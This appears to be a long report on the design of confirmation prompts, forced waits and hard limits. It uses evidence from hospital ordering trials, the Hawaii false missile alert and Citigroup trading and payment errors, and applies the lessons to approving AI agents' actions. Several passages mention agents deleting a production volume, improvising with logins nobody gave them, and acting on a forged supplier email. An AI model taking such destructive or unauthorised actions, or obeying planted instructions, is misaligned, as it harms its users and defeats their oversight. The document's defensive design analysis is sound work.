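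Prisma 8 has a check of this kind for changes to a database's structure. Each planned change specifies the version of the database it starts from, and Prisma will not run it on a database in any other state. Madden argues more broadly that warnings are the wrong tool for agents, and Prisma 8 has no reset command. He was promoting the new version, but he admits that no tool can stop an agent with the database's login details from connecting directly and running any command.

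Railway's dashboard handles typed confirmation better. When alfer-svg asked Railway's built-in agent to remove the volume, the agent only prepared the deletion. The customer then typed the name into a separate dialog and committed the change. This confirmation was useful because it came from a person, through a channel the agent was not using. A second agent controlling the customer's browser could presumably have typed the name too.

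This separation is easy to lose. Railway also rents out machines for running coding agents, and according to its *Cloud Agents* page, these come with the company's command-line tool already logged in to the user's account. That tool can delete volumes, and it has an option to skip the confirmation prompt. An agent that can also read its user's email might open the message meant to warn the user. A fresh fingerprint or a code on a separate device, of the sort European payment rules require, is harder for an agent to supply, unless someone has given it access to the device.

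## Wrong-patient orders in hospitals: retyping, waiting and being stopped

Hospital researchers have measured how many errors a typed confirmation or a short forced delay prevents in ordinary work, an effect that software companies mostly assume. Clinicians in almost all American hospitals now enter orders for drugs, scans and blood tests into a computer. Each order goes into whichever patient's record is open, so a doctor with the wrong record open orders one patient's treatment for another. Researchers have tested retyping and waiting as ways to prevent these wrong-patient orders. They have also tested a near-complete block on ordering a dangerous combination of two drugs.

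### The wrong record on the screen

Jason Adelman, a physician who studies patient safety, and his colleagues telephoned clinicians soon after they had placed an order for the wrong patient. Interruptions accounted for 80.6% of the errors and clicks on an adjacent name for only 10.6%, according to *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors* (Spector, Grauer and colleagues, 2026). People who studied the early ordering systems had relied on focus groups and surveys, and concluded that clinicians were clicking the name next to the one they wanted. AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient-safety site, describes a doctor who switches to another patient's record, is interrupted, and returns to the screen having forgotten the switch. Similar names featured in 3.2% of more than 1,500 wrong-patient orders that one New York hospital reviewed.

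These clinicians knew which patient needed the drug, so the error is a slip or a lapse. It is unusually easy to catch with a confirmation step, because a clinician who reads the name at the top of the screen can tell at once whether it is the patient they have in mind. A developer reviewing an agent's command often can't tell so quickly whether it is right and must work out what it would do.

### Errors that clinicians undo

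When Adelman's team designed two alerts against wrong-patient orders, nobody had a way to detect errors in electronic records, so the team could not have told whether the alerts worked. Adelman writes in a 2023 article for the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, that the team therefore built a search of the ordering data. It looks for a pattern called retract-and-reorder, in which a clinician places an order for one patient, cancels it within ten minutes, and places it for a different patient within another ten minutes.

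In *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013) checked the measure against clinicians' own accounts and confirmed that 170 of 223 flagged events (76%) were wrong-patient orders. They then applied it to four hospitals' records for 2009 and estimated that clinicians had placed 5,246 orders for the wrong patients. According to *Our Impact*, a Columbia University page on the group's research, this amounts to 58 in every 100,000 orders, and one inpatient in 37 had an order meant for someone else. Voluntary reports had suggested about nine such orders a year at an average hospital.

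The measure counts only errors that clinicians notice and correct quickly themselves. It misses an order that a supervisor cancels, one that the clinician cancels after 15 minutes, and one that the clinician cancels but never places for the right patient. It also misses errors that nobody notices, which are the most likely to hurt somebody. Spector and colleagues accept this limit but argue that near misses have the same causes as harmful errors and happen up to 100 times as often, so a trial can collect enough of them to compare two designs.

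That defence is reasonable for interruptions but weaker for judging how well an alert works. A confirmation screen might mostly prevent errors that the clinician would have spotted a minute later, and do less to prevent the ones that go unnoticed. The measure would show a large benefit whether or not the screen prevented many unnoticed errors.

Wrong-patient orders are also a small share of clinicians' order-entry errors. In one large health system in 2018, clinicians cancelled 385,965 orders within half an hour of placing them. About 11,500 matched the wrong-patient pattern. Clinicians re-entered another 112,000 for the same patient with some detail changed, such as the dose, and checking the patient's identity would not have prevented those.

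### One click or three identifiers

From December 2010 to June 2011, Adelman and colleagues randomly assigned 4,028 clinicians to three groups and followed them through 901,776 ordering sessions. The control group used the existing ordering system. The second group saw the patient's name, gender and age when they opened the order screen and had to click once to proceed. The third group had to type the patient's initials, gender and age before they could reach the order screen.

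The click reduced the odds of a retract-and-reorder event by 16% (plausible range 2% to 28%), and retyping reduced them by 40% (29% to 50%). The ranges come close but do not overlap, so retyping very probably worked better than the click. The effects on real wrong-patient errors may be larger, because about a quarter of the events that the measure flags are not wrong-patient errors, and an identity check is unlikely to affect those. If the alerts had no effect on those events, retyping prevented just over half of the real errors.

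This is evidence against Raskin's claim that typing a name only draws attention to the typing. The trial can't show why retyping did better, though, because retyping took both more time and more thought. It added 6.6 seconds to each session, according to *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016), which describes a later project at St Barnabas, a New York hospital.

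St Barnabas required emergency department clinicians to enter the patient's initials and year of birth before ordering. Near-miss wrong-patient orders fell by 35% in eight weeks, close to the result of the randomised trial, though a before-and-after project this short can't rule out other causes. Staff sometimes realised they had the wrong patient before they typed anything. Part of the benefit therefore seems to come from the interruption, and the typing itself may matter less than pausing to look again.

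The St Barnabas team also identified a way round the check. Their alert covered about three-quarters of the screen but left the patient's details visible, so a clinician could copy the initials and year of birth from the open record. Copied details always match that record, so the check passes even when the record is the wrong one. Retyping can catch the error only if the clinician types the intended patient's details from memory.

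Clinicians also got faster with the function, which added 6.2 seconds per session at first and 4.0 seconds among those who knew it well. They may have been typing faster or taking less care, and the timings don't show which.

US federal guidance now recommends that clinicians enter the patient's initials before signing an order, and Columbia University attributes the recommendation to the trial. Epic, the largest American supplier of hospital records software, later built a verification alert into its system.

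### A 2.5-second wait, two years on

Clinicians have many chances to become habituated to an identity screen that appears before every set of orders. In *Intercepting Wrong-Patient Orders in a Computerized Provider Order Entry System*, Green, Hripcsak and colleagues (2015) studied such a screen in five New York emergency departments. It opened at the start of each ordering session, and clinicians had to wait 2.5 seconds before confirming the patient's identity.

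Wrong-patient orders fell immediately from 2.0 to 1.4 per 1,000 orders, a 30% reduction, according to NEJM Journal Watch, a digest of medical research. Green and colleagues still found a drop when they compared the emergency departments with inpatient wards. Two years later the rate was 24.8% below where it had started, so roughly a sixth of the initial reduction had been lost.

That is a much gentler decline than Anthropic reported for its testers within a single session. One reason may be that a clinician can check the screen by glancing at a name, whereas a tester had to read and understand a command. The forced wait may also help, because clinicians cannot click through it any faster in the second year than in the first.

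Two features of the study make its long-run result less certain. Green and colleagues did not assign the screen at random, so other changes in those departments over the two years could have raised or lowered the error rate. The clinicians probably changed too. Residents placed 51% of the orders, according to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, and residents are doctors in training who move on after a few years. Some people using the screen at the end may therefore have been fairly new to it, which would make the study better evidence of how a department gets used to a screen than of how a person does.

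The study also had no group that saw the same screen without the wait. Adelman's click alert is the nearest comparison, and its 16% reduction is about half of Green's. The 2.5-second wait may explain some of that gap, but the hospitals, screens and study designs all differed.

Clinicians spent an average of 4.2 seconds on the screen, though only 2.5 were compulsory. They took slightly longer when they then reported having the wrong patient (4.9 seconds, compared with 4.1 otherwise).

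### Hours of clinicians' time per error

Green and colleagues put the cost at 1.5 hours of physician time for each retract-and-reorder event prevented. Seconds turn into hours because the errors are rare:

time per error prevented = time per screen ÷ (errors per screen × share of errors prevented)

The screen took 4.2 seconds each time and appeared about 30 times a shift, adding about 2.1 minutes. At that rate, a physician would spend 1.5 hours on nearly 1,300 screens, over about 43 shifts, for every error prevented.

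The same sum for Adelman's trial needs an error rate per session. ECRI's *Two Interventions to Reduce Wrong-Patient CPOE Orders* (2012) gives 3,281,544 orders over the trial, or about 3.6 per session. At the 2009 rate of 58 wrong-patient orders per 100,000, that makes about 2.1 per 1,000 sessions. Retyping prevents 40% of these:

6.6 seconds ÷ (0.0021 × 0.40) ≈ 7,900 seconds, or about 2.2 hours

This figure is rough because it uses an error rate from an earlier year and counts every wrong-patient order separately, although one ordering session for the wrong patient can produce several.

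| Design | Fall in wrong-patient events | Time per session | Clinician time per event prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click to verify (Adelman and colleagues) | 16% | One click | About 0.8 hours for each second the click takes |
| Retype three identifiers (Adelman and colleagues) | 40% | 6.6 s | About 2.2 hours |
| Confirm after a 2.5-second wait (Green and colleagues) | 30%, then 24.8% after two years | 4.2 s | 1.5 hours |

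The click may not be the most time-efficient of the three. If reading the name and clicking took 2.6 seconds, the click would take as much time per error prevented as retyping, while preventing fewer than half as many errors.

Green's study appeared beside an editorial by Robert Wears titled "'Just a Few Seconds of Your Time…' at Least 130 Million Times a Year". At 4.2 seconds each, 130 million screens a year would take about 150,000 hours of physicians' time and, at the rate in Green's study, prevent about 100,000 wrong-patient orders.

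Whether that time is well spent depends on how valuable it is to prevent an event. This is hard to judge because the measure counts errors that clinicians caught themselves, usually before anything happened to a patient. If near misses are 100 times as common as errors that reach patients, and the screen reduces both equally, clinicians spend closer to 150 hours for each error it stops from reaching a patient. Many of those errors would do little damage, since only 21% of the cancelled orders in Green's study were for medicines.

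The screen may also prevent more errors than the retract-and-reorder measure shows. *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* reports that clinicians in Green's study abandoned about one session in 200 because they had the wrong patient, or about six sessions for every retract-and-reorder event prevented. Some of these clinicians would surely have noticed the error while filling in the order. Others might have placed the order and never noticed, and no estimate of the benefit includes those errors.

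The formula also shows why choosing which actions trigger a check matters as much as the check itself. If the share of screens that guard against a real error halves, the time spent per error prevented doubles. A hospital can't easily limit the check to some sessions, because any session might have the wrong record open, but a company running agents can reserve its slow confirmations for deletions and payments.

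### Showing the patient without stopping the doctor

Other measures against wrong-patient orders are meant to make the right patient more obvious without adding a step. One is to limit how many records a clinician can have open at once. Federal guidance had recommended a limit of one, based on expert opinion. Adelman, Applebaum and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Effect of Restriction of the Number of Concurrently Open Records*, with 3,356 clinicians and nearly 4.5 million ordering sessions. Some clinicians could open one record and others up to four. The two groups had similar rates of wrong-patient orders, according to Columbia University Irving Medical Center. A clinician limited to one record can still open the wrong one, or come back from an interruption with a different patient in mind.

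Patient photographs have done better. Salmasian, Blanchfield and colleagues (2020), in *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record*, examined 2.6 million orders for nearly 72,000 patients and found significantly fewer wrong-patient orders when the patient's photograph appeared at the top of the record. Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues (2024), in *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events*, found 40% lower odds of such events with photographs in a children's hospital system, after adjusting for differences between patients, clinicians and types of order.

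A 40% reduction would match that from retyping, and would take none of the clinicians' time once somebody has taken the picture. But nobody assigned the photographs at random. Patients with a photograph on file may have been in hospital longer and be better known to staff, and adjustment only partly removes such differences. The results do agree with what Hossain and colleagues found for agent approvals.

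### A stop that delayed needed treatment

A clinician who orders two interacting drugs may have meant to order both. Warfarin prevents blood clots, and patients who take it with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole are much more likely to bleed. Ordering systems already warned about such pairs, but clinicians mostly ignored the warnings, so Brian Strom, an epidemiologist at the University of Pennsylvania, and his colleagues tested a warning that was harder to dismiss.

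Their alert blocked the order. It was a "nearly hard stop" because clinicians could get past it themselves only by stating in the order that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. Otherwise, as HealthExec's *AIM Feature* explains, they had to phone the pharmacist.

The trial began in August 2006 at two Philadelphia hospitals. It randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to the stop or to the hospitals' existing practice, in which a pharmacist called the prescriber about the risky combination. Clinicians assigned to the stop did not order the drug in the ten minutes after 57.2% of 194 alerts, compared with 13.5% of 148 alerts in the other group.

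*Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) tested a softer design, an alert about warfarin and a group of common painkillers. Clinicians had to respond to the alert but could then carry on. It did not change their prescribing compared with an ordinary passive warning.

The ethics board overseeing the trial of the near-hard stop at first objected to it. The board thought the stop was bound to work, so it would be wrong to withhold it from the control group. It agreed to the trial on condition that someone monitored the patients. In February 2007 the board ended the trial early, after four patients in the stop group had received a drug they needed late. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*.

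Penn Medicine, the university's health system, said that none of the four patients was harmed, but Strom told Fierce Healthcare (*How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?*) that the stop "actually hurt people". They may disagree only about whether a delay in needed treatment counts as harm.

The benefit is just as hard to measure. Clinicians in the stop group did not go on to order the drug after 111 of 194 alerts, compared with about 26 if they had behaved like the control group. The stop therefore changed about 85 decisions, roughly 21 for each patient whose treatment was delayed. But the trial measured orders, not bleeding, and some of those 85 patients may have needed both drugs. Strom said that about 300 patients a year at the two hospitals received both, and that this was the right treatment for some, such as certain people with HIV. David Bates, a physician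 in Boston, argued in an editorial that patients who missed the antibiotic faced a greater risk from the delay than from the drug interaction.

Strom thought the delays probably happened because prescribers got distracted partway through and never phoned the pharmacist. Distraction is also the main cause of wrong-patient orders. A doctor who walks away from an identity screen finds it still there on returning, but one whose order was refused has to remember to phone the pharmacist, and meanwhile the patient goes without the drug. Any safeguard that sends people elsewhere for permission has this weakness. For example, an agent's deployment could halt overnight because nobody followed up the request for approval.

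Harm of this kind seems to be uncommon. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review of 69 studies, found that almost all reported better prescribing. Besides the Philadelphia trial, it highlights one study in which surgical infections rose after a hospital introduced an alert to shorten preventive antibiotic courses for heart surgery. In both cases the alert steered clinicians away from a treatment that some patients needed.

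After the trial, the two hospitals adopted a system in which ordering both drugs triggers a call from a pharmacist, who can ask why the patient needs them. Strom would reserve hard stops for orders that are almost never justified, such as isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects, for a pregnant woman.

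## The Hawaii missile alert and three Citigroup errors: slips and mistaken judgments

Most confirmations depend on people comparing what is about to happen with what they want to happen. This comparison could work on hospital identity screens because clinicians knew which patient they meant to treat. If someone wants the wrong thing, the two match, and even a careful reader will confirm.

Four events test this argument. In January 2018 a state agency in Hawaii warned the public of a missile attack that wasn't happening. The other three happened at the bank Citigroup: a payment to a cosmetics company's lenders in 2020, a share order in 2022 and a credit to a customer's account in 2024. Each error got past a confirmation prompt, a second person or both. Investigators rarely write reports about confirmations that worked, so these cases can show how a confirmation fails but not how often.

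### The comparison a confirmation asks for

A confirmation prompt can expose a slip only if it differs from the prompt that the intended action would have produced. "Delete this database?" looks the same whichever database the developer clicked on, so even an attentive developer can't tell from it that they clicked on the wrong one.

Naming the database helps a developer who clicked on the wrong one, but not a developer who has mistaken the production database for the test copy. That developer needs information they lacked when they made the plan, such as the fact that customers had written to the database within the last minute.

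If this argument is right, a prompt that shows the actual target should stop most slips, but one that only repeats the request should fail to stop mistaken judgments. The four cases support the claim about mistaken judgments better than the claim about slips.

### Hawaii: the same question for a test and a real attack

At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, phones, televisions and radios across Hawaii carried a warning that a ballistic missile was on its way. The Hawaii Emergency Management Agency (2018) blamed human error in a statement that day, and the governor, David Ige, said that an employee had pushed the wrong button, which would have been a slip.

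The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US broadcasting and phone regulator, disagreed. According to MPR News (2018), its preliminary report found that the officer who sent the alert had mistaken a drill for a real emergency, rather than picked the wrong item from a menu.

*False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018), by an FCC attorney, traced the misunderstanding to a recording. The night-shift supervisor, who had decided to test the incoming day shift without notice, phoned its officers, pretended to be US Pacific Command, the military headquarters, and played them a message. The message began and ended with the word "exercise" repeated three times, but the middle used wording from a real alert, including "this is not a drill". Three officers heard it on a speakerphone. The one at the alert terminal later wrote of hearing "this is not a drill" but not "exercise". The day-shift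 supervisor could have corrected them, but was elsewhere and thought the drill was for the departing night shift.

The officer chose the live missile alert from a menu that listed live and test messages together. The software then asked, "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?" The officer clicked yes and, if the written statement is true, did want to send it.

This prompt would not have caught a slip either. The software displayed the same question for tests and live alerts, and it didn't repeat the text of the message. An officer who meant to send a test but picked the live alert by accident would have seen the same words and also clicked yes.

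Nobody has fully tested the officer's account. The officer refused to speak to the FCC, and Wiley said that staff could not judge whether the officer had believed in the attack or had known it was a drill and sent the live alert by accident. But he noted that the officer correctly remembered the words "this is not a drill". The FCC's final report, in April 2018, stated plainly that the employee believed the threat was real, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error*. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Hawaii's False Missile Alert* calls the point contested. The prompt would have let the alert through in either case.

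A check with the other officers in the room or with Pacific Command could have stopped the alert. The other officers had heard "exercise" and knew it was a drill. Pacific Command knew there had been no launch, and the agency's director phoned it at 8:10, three minutes after the alert went out.

The agency had not required anyone to consult a colleague before sending a missile alert. It now requires two authorised officers to sign in and validate every alert and every test. The rule would very probably have prevented the false alert that morning, because any colleague the officer asked would have said it was an exercise. But if the recording had left out the word "exercise", all three officers might have believed the attack was real, and two of them would have validated the alert.

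The inspector general of the US Department of Homeland Security later urged that alerting software let users preview and cancel messages, the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported. A preview would help someone who had picked the wrong message, but it would not have helped an officer who expected an attack, because it would have shown the warning the officer meant to send. Hawaii's emergency management agency cancelled the alert at 8:12, but this helped little because it stopped further transmission without removing the message from people's phones. The agency had no correction ready and did not send one over the same systems until 8:45, 38 minutes after the alert.

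An extra check on a missile warning also has an unusual drawback, because in a real attack every minute spent checking leaves people a minute less to find shelter. Asking a colleague in the same room takes seconds, so the two-officer rule is easier to justify than a compulsory phone call, even though a call to Pacific Command would have given a more reliable answer.

### Revlon: three approvals and one misunderstanding

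In August 2020 Citibank, Citigroup's main bank, meant to pass on $7.8 million in interest to the lenders of Revlon, the cosmetics company. Instead it paid off the loan, sending the lenders about $894 million, most of it the bank's own money. The staff had entered what they intended to enter, although Dickinson Law's *"Bank Error in Your Favor" Only Works in Monopoly* (2022) calls this a "fat finger" mistake, a phrase that normally means a typing slip.

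The interest was due as part of a restructuring of Revlon's loans. As Dickinson Law explains, Citibank's software, Flexcube, could process the restructuring only if staff entered it as though Revlon were repaying the loans in full. Staff also had to direct the principal, the sum originally lent, to an internal account to keep it in the bank. The trial judge found that redirecting the principal required changes to three fields and that the staff had changed one. The person who entered the transaction, the colleague who checked it and the senior manager who approved it all believed that one was enough.

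The checker and the manager did not catch the error because they shared the first person's misunderstanding. Both looked for the internal account in the field where they expected it and found it there.

Before releasing the money, Flexcube showed a warning that funds would leave the bank and asked whether to continue, but it didn't give the amount. The staff expected funds to leave because the lenders were owed interest, so the warning also fit the payment they intended to make. A warning that $894 million was leaving would have given them a reason to stop.

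The Revlon case is therefore an exception to the rule that confirmations cannot catch mistaken judgments. The staff were wrong about what the software would do, so a confirmation that displayed the result could have corrected them. The Hawaii officer was apparently wrong about whether a missile was coming, which nothing in the alerting software could have revealed. Catching an error about the outside world requires evidence from outside the software.

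The bank's attempt to recover the money took two years. Some lenders returned what they had received, but ten asset managers kept about $500 million. In February 2021 the trial judge ruled that they could keep it, partly because the sum matched what Revlon owed them and gave them little reason to suspect an error. An appeals court overturned that ruling on 8 September 2022, according to East & Partners' *Citi Wins Errant Revlon Wire Transfer Appeal* (2022). It held that the loan was not yet due and that the lenders should have asked about such a surprising payment. Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* reports that the bank had settled with all ten by December. The error still led to the departure of Citigroup's chief executive, large fines and orders from regulators to repair its controls, according to The Irish Times' *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with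 $81 trillion instead of $280* (2025).

### The trading error: 711 warnings in one window

On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup's London securities firm wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The order screen had separate fields for the basket's value and the number of units, and the trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the basket came to $444 billion, spread over 349 stocks in 13 countries.

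This was a clear slip, and the trader did check the order. *Final Notice* (2024), the penalty decision by Britain's financial markets regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), describes the events. One field on the screen normally showed the basket's value by multiplying the number of units by the previous day's closing price. The price feed was down that morning, so the software used a price of minus one and the field showed minus 58,000,000, the number the trader expected for a sale of $58 million. Other fields showed the true value, but the trader looked only at this one.

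A pop-up headed "Trade Limit Warning" then showed a single list of 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises large banks and investment firms, counted 65 about hard limits and 646 about soft ones in its *Final Notice* (2024). The trader could cancel everything or click "Override soft warnings", and chose the override without scrolling down.

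| What the limit applied to | Type | Level that day | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the order for one stock | Hard | $2 billion or 200 million shares | Stopped 58 orders worth $248 billion |
| Value of the order for one stock | Soft | $50 million | Trader overrode it |
| Order as a share of the stock's average daily trading | Soft | 30% | Trader overrode it |
| Value of the whole basket | Soft | $100 million | Gave no figure, and trader overrode it |
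| Value of the whole basket | Hard | None in London, $4 billion in New York | Would have cancelled the whole basket |

The most useful soft warning, the one about the basket's total value, failed along with the price feed and said only that the system could not find the total because market data was missing. An attentive reader could still have spotted the error from the other warnings. A $58 million basket of 349 stocks averages about $166,000 a stock, so a warning that a single order exceeded $50 million could not have come from the basket the trader meant to sell. But the list repeated this clue hundreds of times, which made it look routine.

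A final confirmation box then gave the total value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, which was more than 3,000 times what the trader intended. The trader clicked OK. This is the hardest fact to reconcile with the claim that confirmations expose slips, because the box showed the discrepancy in a single number. The FCA does not explain why the trader missed it. The reassuring figure a minute earlier may have convinced the trader that the order was correct, or traders may have been used to clicking through these boxes.

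The trading algorithm was designed to sell the shares gradually over the day. As it began, automatic controls in the system suspended 242 of the 284 orders that had reached the algorithm, but it still sold $1.4 billion of shares in about 14 minutes. An index of European shares outside Britain fell to just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

The monitoring teams didn't stop the order. The desk that normally monitored such orders had handed over to another team because of leave. That team received 284 alerts about very large orders but did not act on them, as its members were busy phoning trading desks and reading newswires to find out why the market was falling. A second monitoring team's system filtered out most of the alerts, and that team sent its first email about 20 minutes after the order had ended.

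At 09:07 the trader opened a separate risk system, which measured the firm's actual position. The trader expected to see a positive exposure of about $1.1 billion but saw a negative one of $800 million that was growing quickly. The trader went back to the order screen, found the mistake and cancelled the order at 09:10.

### What the regulators faulted

The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined it £33.9 million. Both faulted the pop-up, which let traders override every soft limit at once without reading the list. The FCA said that well-designed pop-ups allow traders to pause and review an order, as supporters of friction argue. But its most serious criticism was that the firm had no hard limit on the value of a whole basket, which it called the main safeguard against errors of this kind.

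Such a limit need not cause the delays that the hospitals' near-hard stop did by blocking a drug combination that was sometimes right. The New York desk's $4 billion limit was about 70 times the London trader's intended order and less than a hundredth of the erroneous one. A hard stop set that far above ordinary business can catch gross slips while interrupting almost nobody, although it would not have stopped an order only ten times too big.

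The New York desk had used its limit since May 2013, nine years before the error, but nobody had added it in London. The firm also had a gap like the one that exposed PocketOS. Its hard limit on orders larger than 95% of a stock's average daily trading covered orders sent directly to exchanges, but not those sent through the algorithms. The FCA found that this limit, too, would have blocked the whole basket if it had covered those orders.

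Hard limits also become less effective if nobody maintains them. One control suspended trading in a stock once its price had moved too far. The firm had widened the permitted move from 5% to 15% during the pandemic volatility of March 2020 and had not reviewed it in the two years since. It restored the 5% limit four days after the error. It also added the $4 billion basket limit and the 95% limit, and cut the hard limit on a single stock's order from $2 billion to $250 million.

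The firm had received earlier warnings about its controls. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, in May 2018 a client asked the firm to buy and sell the same block of 3.5 million shares at the closing price. The exchange rejected both orders as too large. Staff resent most of the purchase in smaller orders in time, but they didn't see the alert about the rejected sale until the closing auction was over. The firm lost $2.7 million. Its monitoring system listed alerts without ranking them by size or urgency, and the firm concluded that it should rank them. Four years later, a different system showed the trader 711 warnings in one list.

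### The $81 trillion credit

In April 2024 Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion when it meant to credit $280. The mistaken amount was more than one and a half times the combined value of all the companies in the S&P 500 (Fortune, 2025).

A screening system had blocked four small payments to a customer's escrow account in Brazil as possible sanctions breaches. Staff soon cleared them, but the payments stayed stuck. The technology team told a payments employee to enter them by hand on a backup screen that the bank rarely used. The screen's amount field was prefilled with 15 zeros, which the employee failed to delete. A second official, whose job was to check the transaction, missed the error too, and the payment went into the queue for the next morning. A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances 90 minutes after the payment posted, and the bank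 reversed it several hours later.

Nobody has reported what the second official saw. If the screen showed the amount, as seems likely, the official had all the information needed and overlooked it. The third employee looked first at the payment's effect on the balances, where $81 trillion is hard to miss. The payment also waited overnight between approval and processing, and there is no sign that anyone checked it again during that time. By contrast, Railway's 48-hour hold includes an email to the customer.

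Citigroup told the Financial Times, whose report The Irish Times reprinted, that its controls would have stopped any money from leaving the bank. No money left, and the bank described the event as a reason to automate more and enter less by hand. The newspaper also reported that Citigroup had 10 near misses of $1 billion or more in 2024 and 13 in 2023, which former regulators and bank risk managers called unusual for their size. Banks don't have to report near misses, so nobody can compare Citigroup with its rivals or count how many errors a second checker stopped before they became near misses.

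In all three Citigroup errors, staff were using a workaround, a factor that the division into slips and mistaken judgments leaves out. The Revlon team had to enter a transaction as a repayment when it wasn't one, the payments employee was on a backup screen, and the trader's usual alternative for building a basket, a spreadsheet tool, was unavailable that morning. People using an unfamiliar process have less idea of what a normal screen looks like, so a strange figure surprises them less. A checker is probably no more familiar with the process than they are.

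### A stronger version of the argument

The trading error and the $81 trillion credit are strong evidence that slips can get past confirmations, which complicates the simple argument that confirmations catch slips and miss mistaken judgments. A single number would have exposed either error, but the trader received it after a window of bundled, dismissible warnings, and the payments employee's screen supplied the wrong digits.

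A check can also catch a mistaken judgment if it brings in something the first person didn't know. The Revlon staff needed to know how much money would leave the bank, and the Hawaii officer needed a colleague who had heard the word "exercise". Fraud victims are a harder case because they often confirm a payment willingly after a warning has described the kind of fraud they are in.

Unlike all of these people, an agent's approver reviews an action that the agent chose. If an agent wrongly believes that a database is the test copy, it has made a mistaken judgment. To the developer who gave it the task, the error can look like a slip, because the proposed target isn't the one the developer had in mind. A plain confirmation can therefore catch some of an agent's mistaken judgments if the prompt identifies the target in terms the developer recognises.

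Often, though, the developer has nothing in mind to compare it with. Crane wanted the agent to finish a routine task in staging and had no intention about storage volumes. He would have learned very little from a prompt to approve the deletion of a volume identified by a long code. If he had read that the volume belonged to production and that the newest backup he could restore was three months old, he would almost certainly have refused.

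The following facts would be new to most approvers, and systems could gather many of them automatically:

| Fact shown with the proposed action | Where it should come from | Error it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| What the target is, which environment it belongs to and when anyone last used it | The service that holds it | The agent has confused test data with live data |
| The total effect, such as rows deleted, people emailed or money leaving | A trial run, or the service that will carry out the action | The command does more than its name suggests |
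| How the size compares with the user's request and with similar past actions | The request and the service's records | A number is in the wrong field or has extra zeros |
| Whether anyone can reverse it, and the date of the newest usable backup | The hosting service | The approver assumes that a mistake would be cheap |
| Whether the agent has left its plan, or is using a login nobody gave it for this task | The log of its actions | The agent is improvising around an obstacle |
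| Evidence for the reason behind the action | A person or record outside the agent's session | The agent is acting on a forged or misread instruction |

The middle column matters as much as the first, because a description written by the agent is likely to contain the agent's mistake, as it presumably would have at PocketOS.

### Missing figures, batches and their limits

The trading error also suggests that when an approval system for agents can't obtain one of these facts, it should hold the action until the figure is available or say at the top of the prompt that the size of the effect is unknown. Twice that morning the software lacked a price and carried on, once by substituting minus one and once by reporting that it had no total. Holding would delay legitimate work during an outage in a minor service, and staff might look for a workaround, so it makes most sense for irreversible deletions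 and payments.

Agents often ask for approval of several actions at once, which recreates the problem of the 711 warnings. A prompt for 300 file deletions could show the total and the most unusual items first, with the full list available. If a rule blocks one command in an agent's batch, it is safer to pause the rest. Citigroup's hard limits removed 58 impossible orders from the basket and let the other 291 proceed, although an order that breaks a hard limit is good evidence that something is wrong with the whole set.

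An approver who sees six facts on every prompt may soon stop reading them. Hossain and colleagues' better-informed reviewers also took longer over each decision. A company could show the full set only when the action is hard to reverse or one of the facts is unusual, such as a recent write to a database that the agent describes as a test copy.

No trial run can supply the last fact in the table. Suppose an agent that handles invoices reads an email saying that a supplier has changed banks, and proposes to pay a genuine bill into the new account. The amount is correct and normal for that kind of payment. The approver can find out whether a criminal wrote the email only by calling the supplier on a phone number the company already had. That takes longer than answering any prompt, as a call to Pacific Command would have, but delaying an invoice payment by an hour rarely hurts anyone.

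## Experiments on forced waits and required effort, from software installers to AI assistants

A forced delay gives people time to think, but they may spend it waiting for the button to work. It is unclear which happened with the hospital identity screen, because every clinician who saw it had both a wait and a patient's name to check. Experiments can separate the effect of waiting from the effect of a task by giving some people a wait and others something to do. Security researchers ran such experiments on software installers in 2012 and 2013, and three groups published related ones on AI assistants in 2026. Participants judged an installer or worked with a chatbot, but none approved an agent's actions, so the results apply to approval prompts only by analogy.

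### A misspelled publisher

Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013), in *Your Attention Please*, paid people a dollar to review three online games without telling them that the study was about security. The researchers secretly ran the third game's website, which displayed a message that the game needed a Microsoft plugin and then an imitation Windows installation dialog. About half of the 2,277 people who reached the dialog saw Microsoft as the publisher. The rest saw "Miicr0s0ft", with an extra letter and two zeros.

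Some people saw a plain dialog and others saw one of 11 variations, with roughly 90 to 100 people for each combination of dialog and publisher. In the variations that added friction, the install button was disabled at first, but people could cancel immediately. One variation highlighted the publisher's name and disabled the button for five seconds. Another required people to move the mouse across the name, and another required them to retype it, with pasting disabled.

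| Version of the dialog | Installed from "Miicr0s0ft" | Installed from "Miicr0s0ft" and could not identify the name afterwards | Installed from Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 61% | 51% | 63% |
| Extra pop-up asking people to look at the publisher | 55% | 46% | 68% |
| Highlighted name and five-second wait | 31% | 15% | 60% |
| Swipe across the name | 36% | 26% | 56% |
| Retype the name | 32% | 8% | 60% |

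With the plain dialog, people installed the suspicious software almost as often as the genuine software. The five-second wait halved suspicious installations and hardly affected genuine ones. Retyping took people longer and did no better on that measure.

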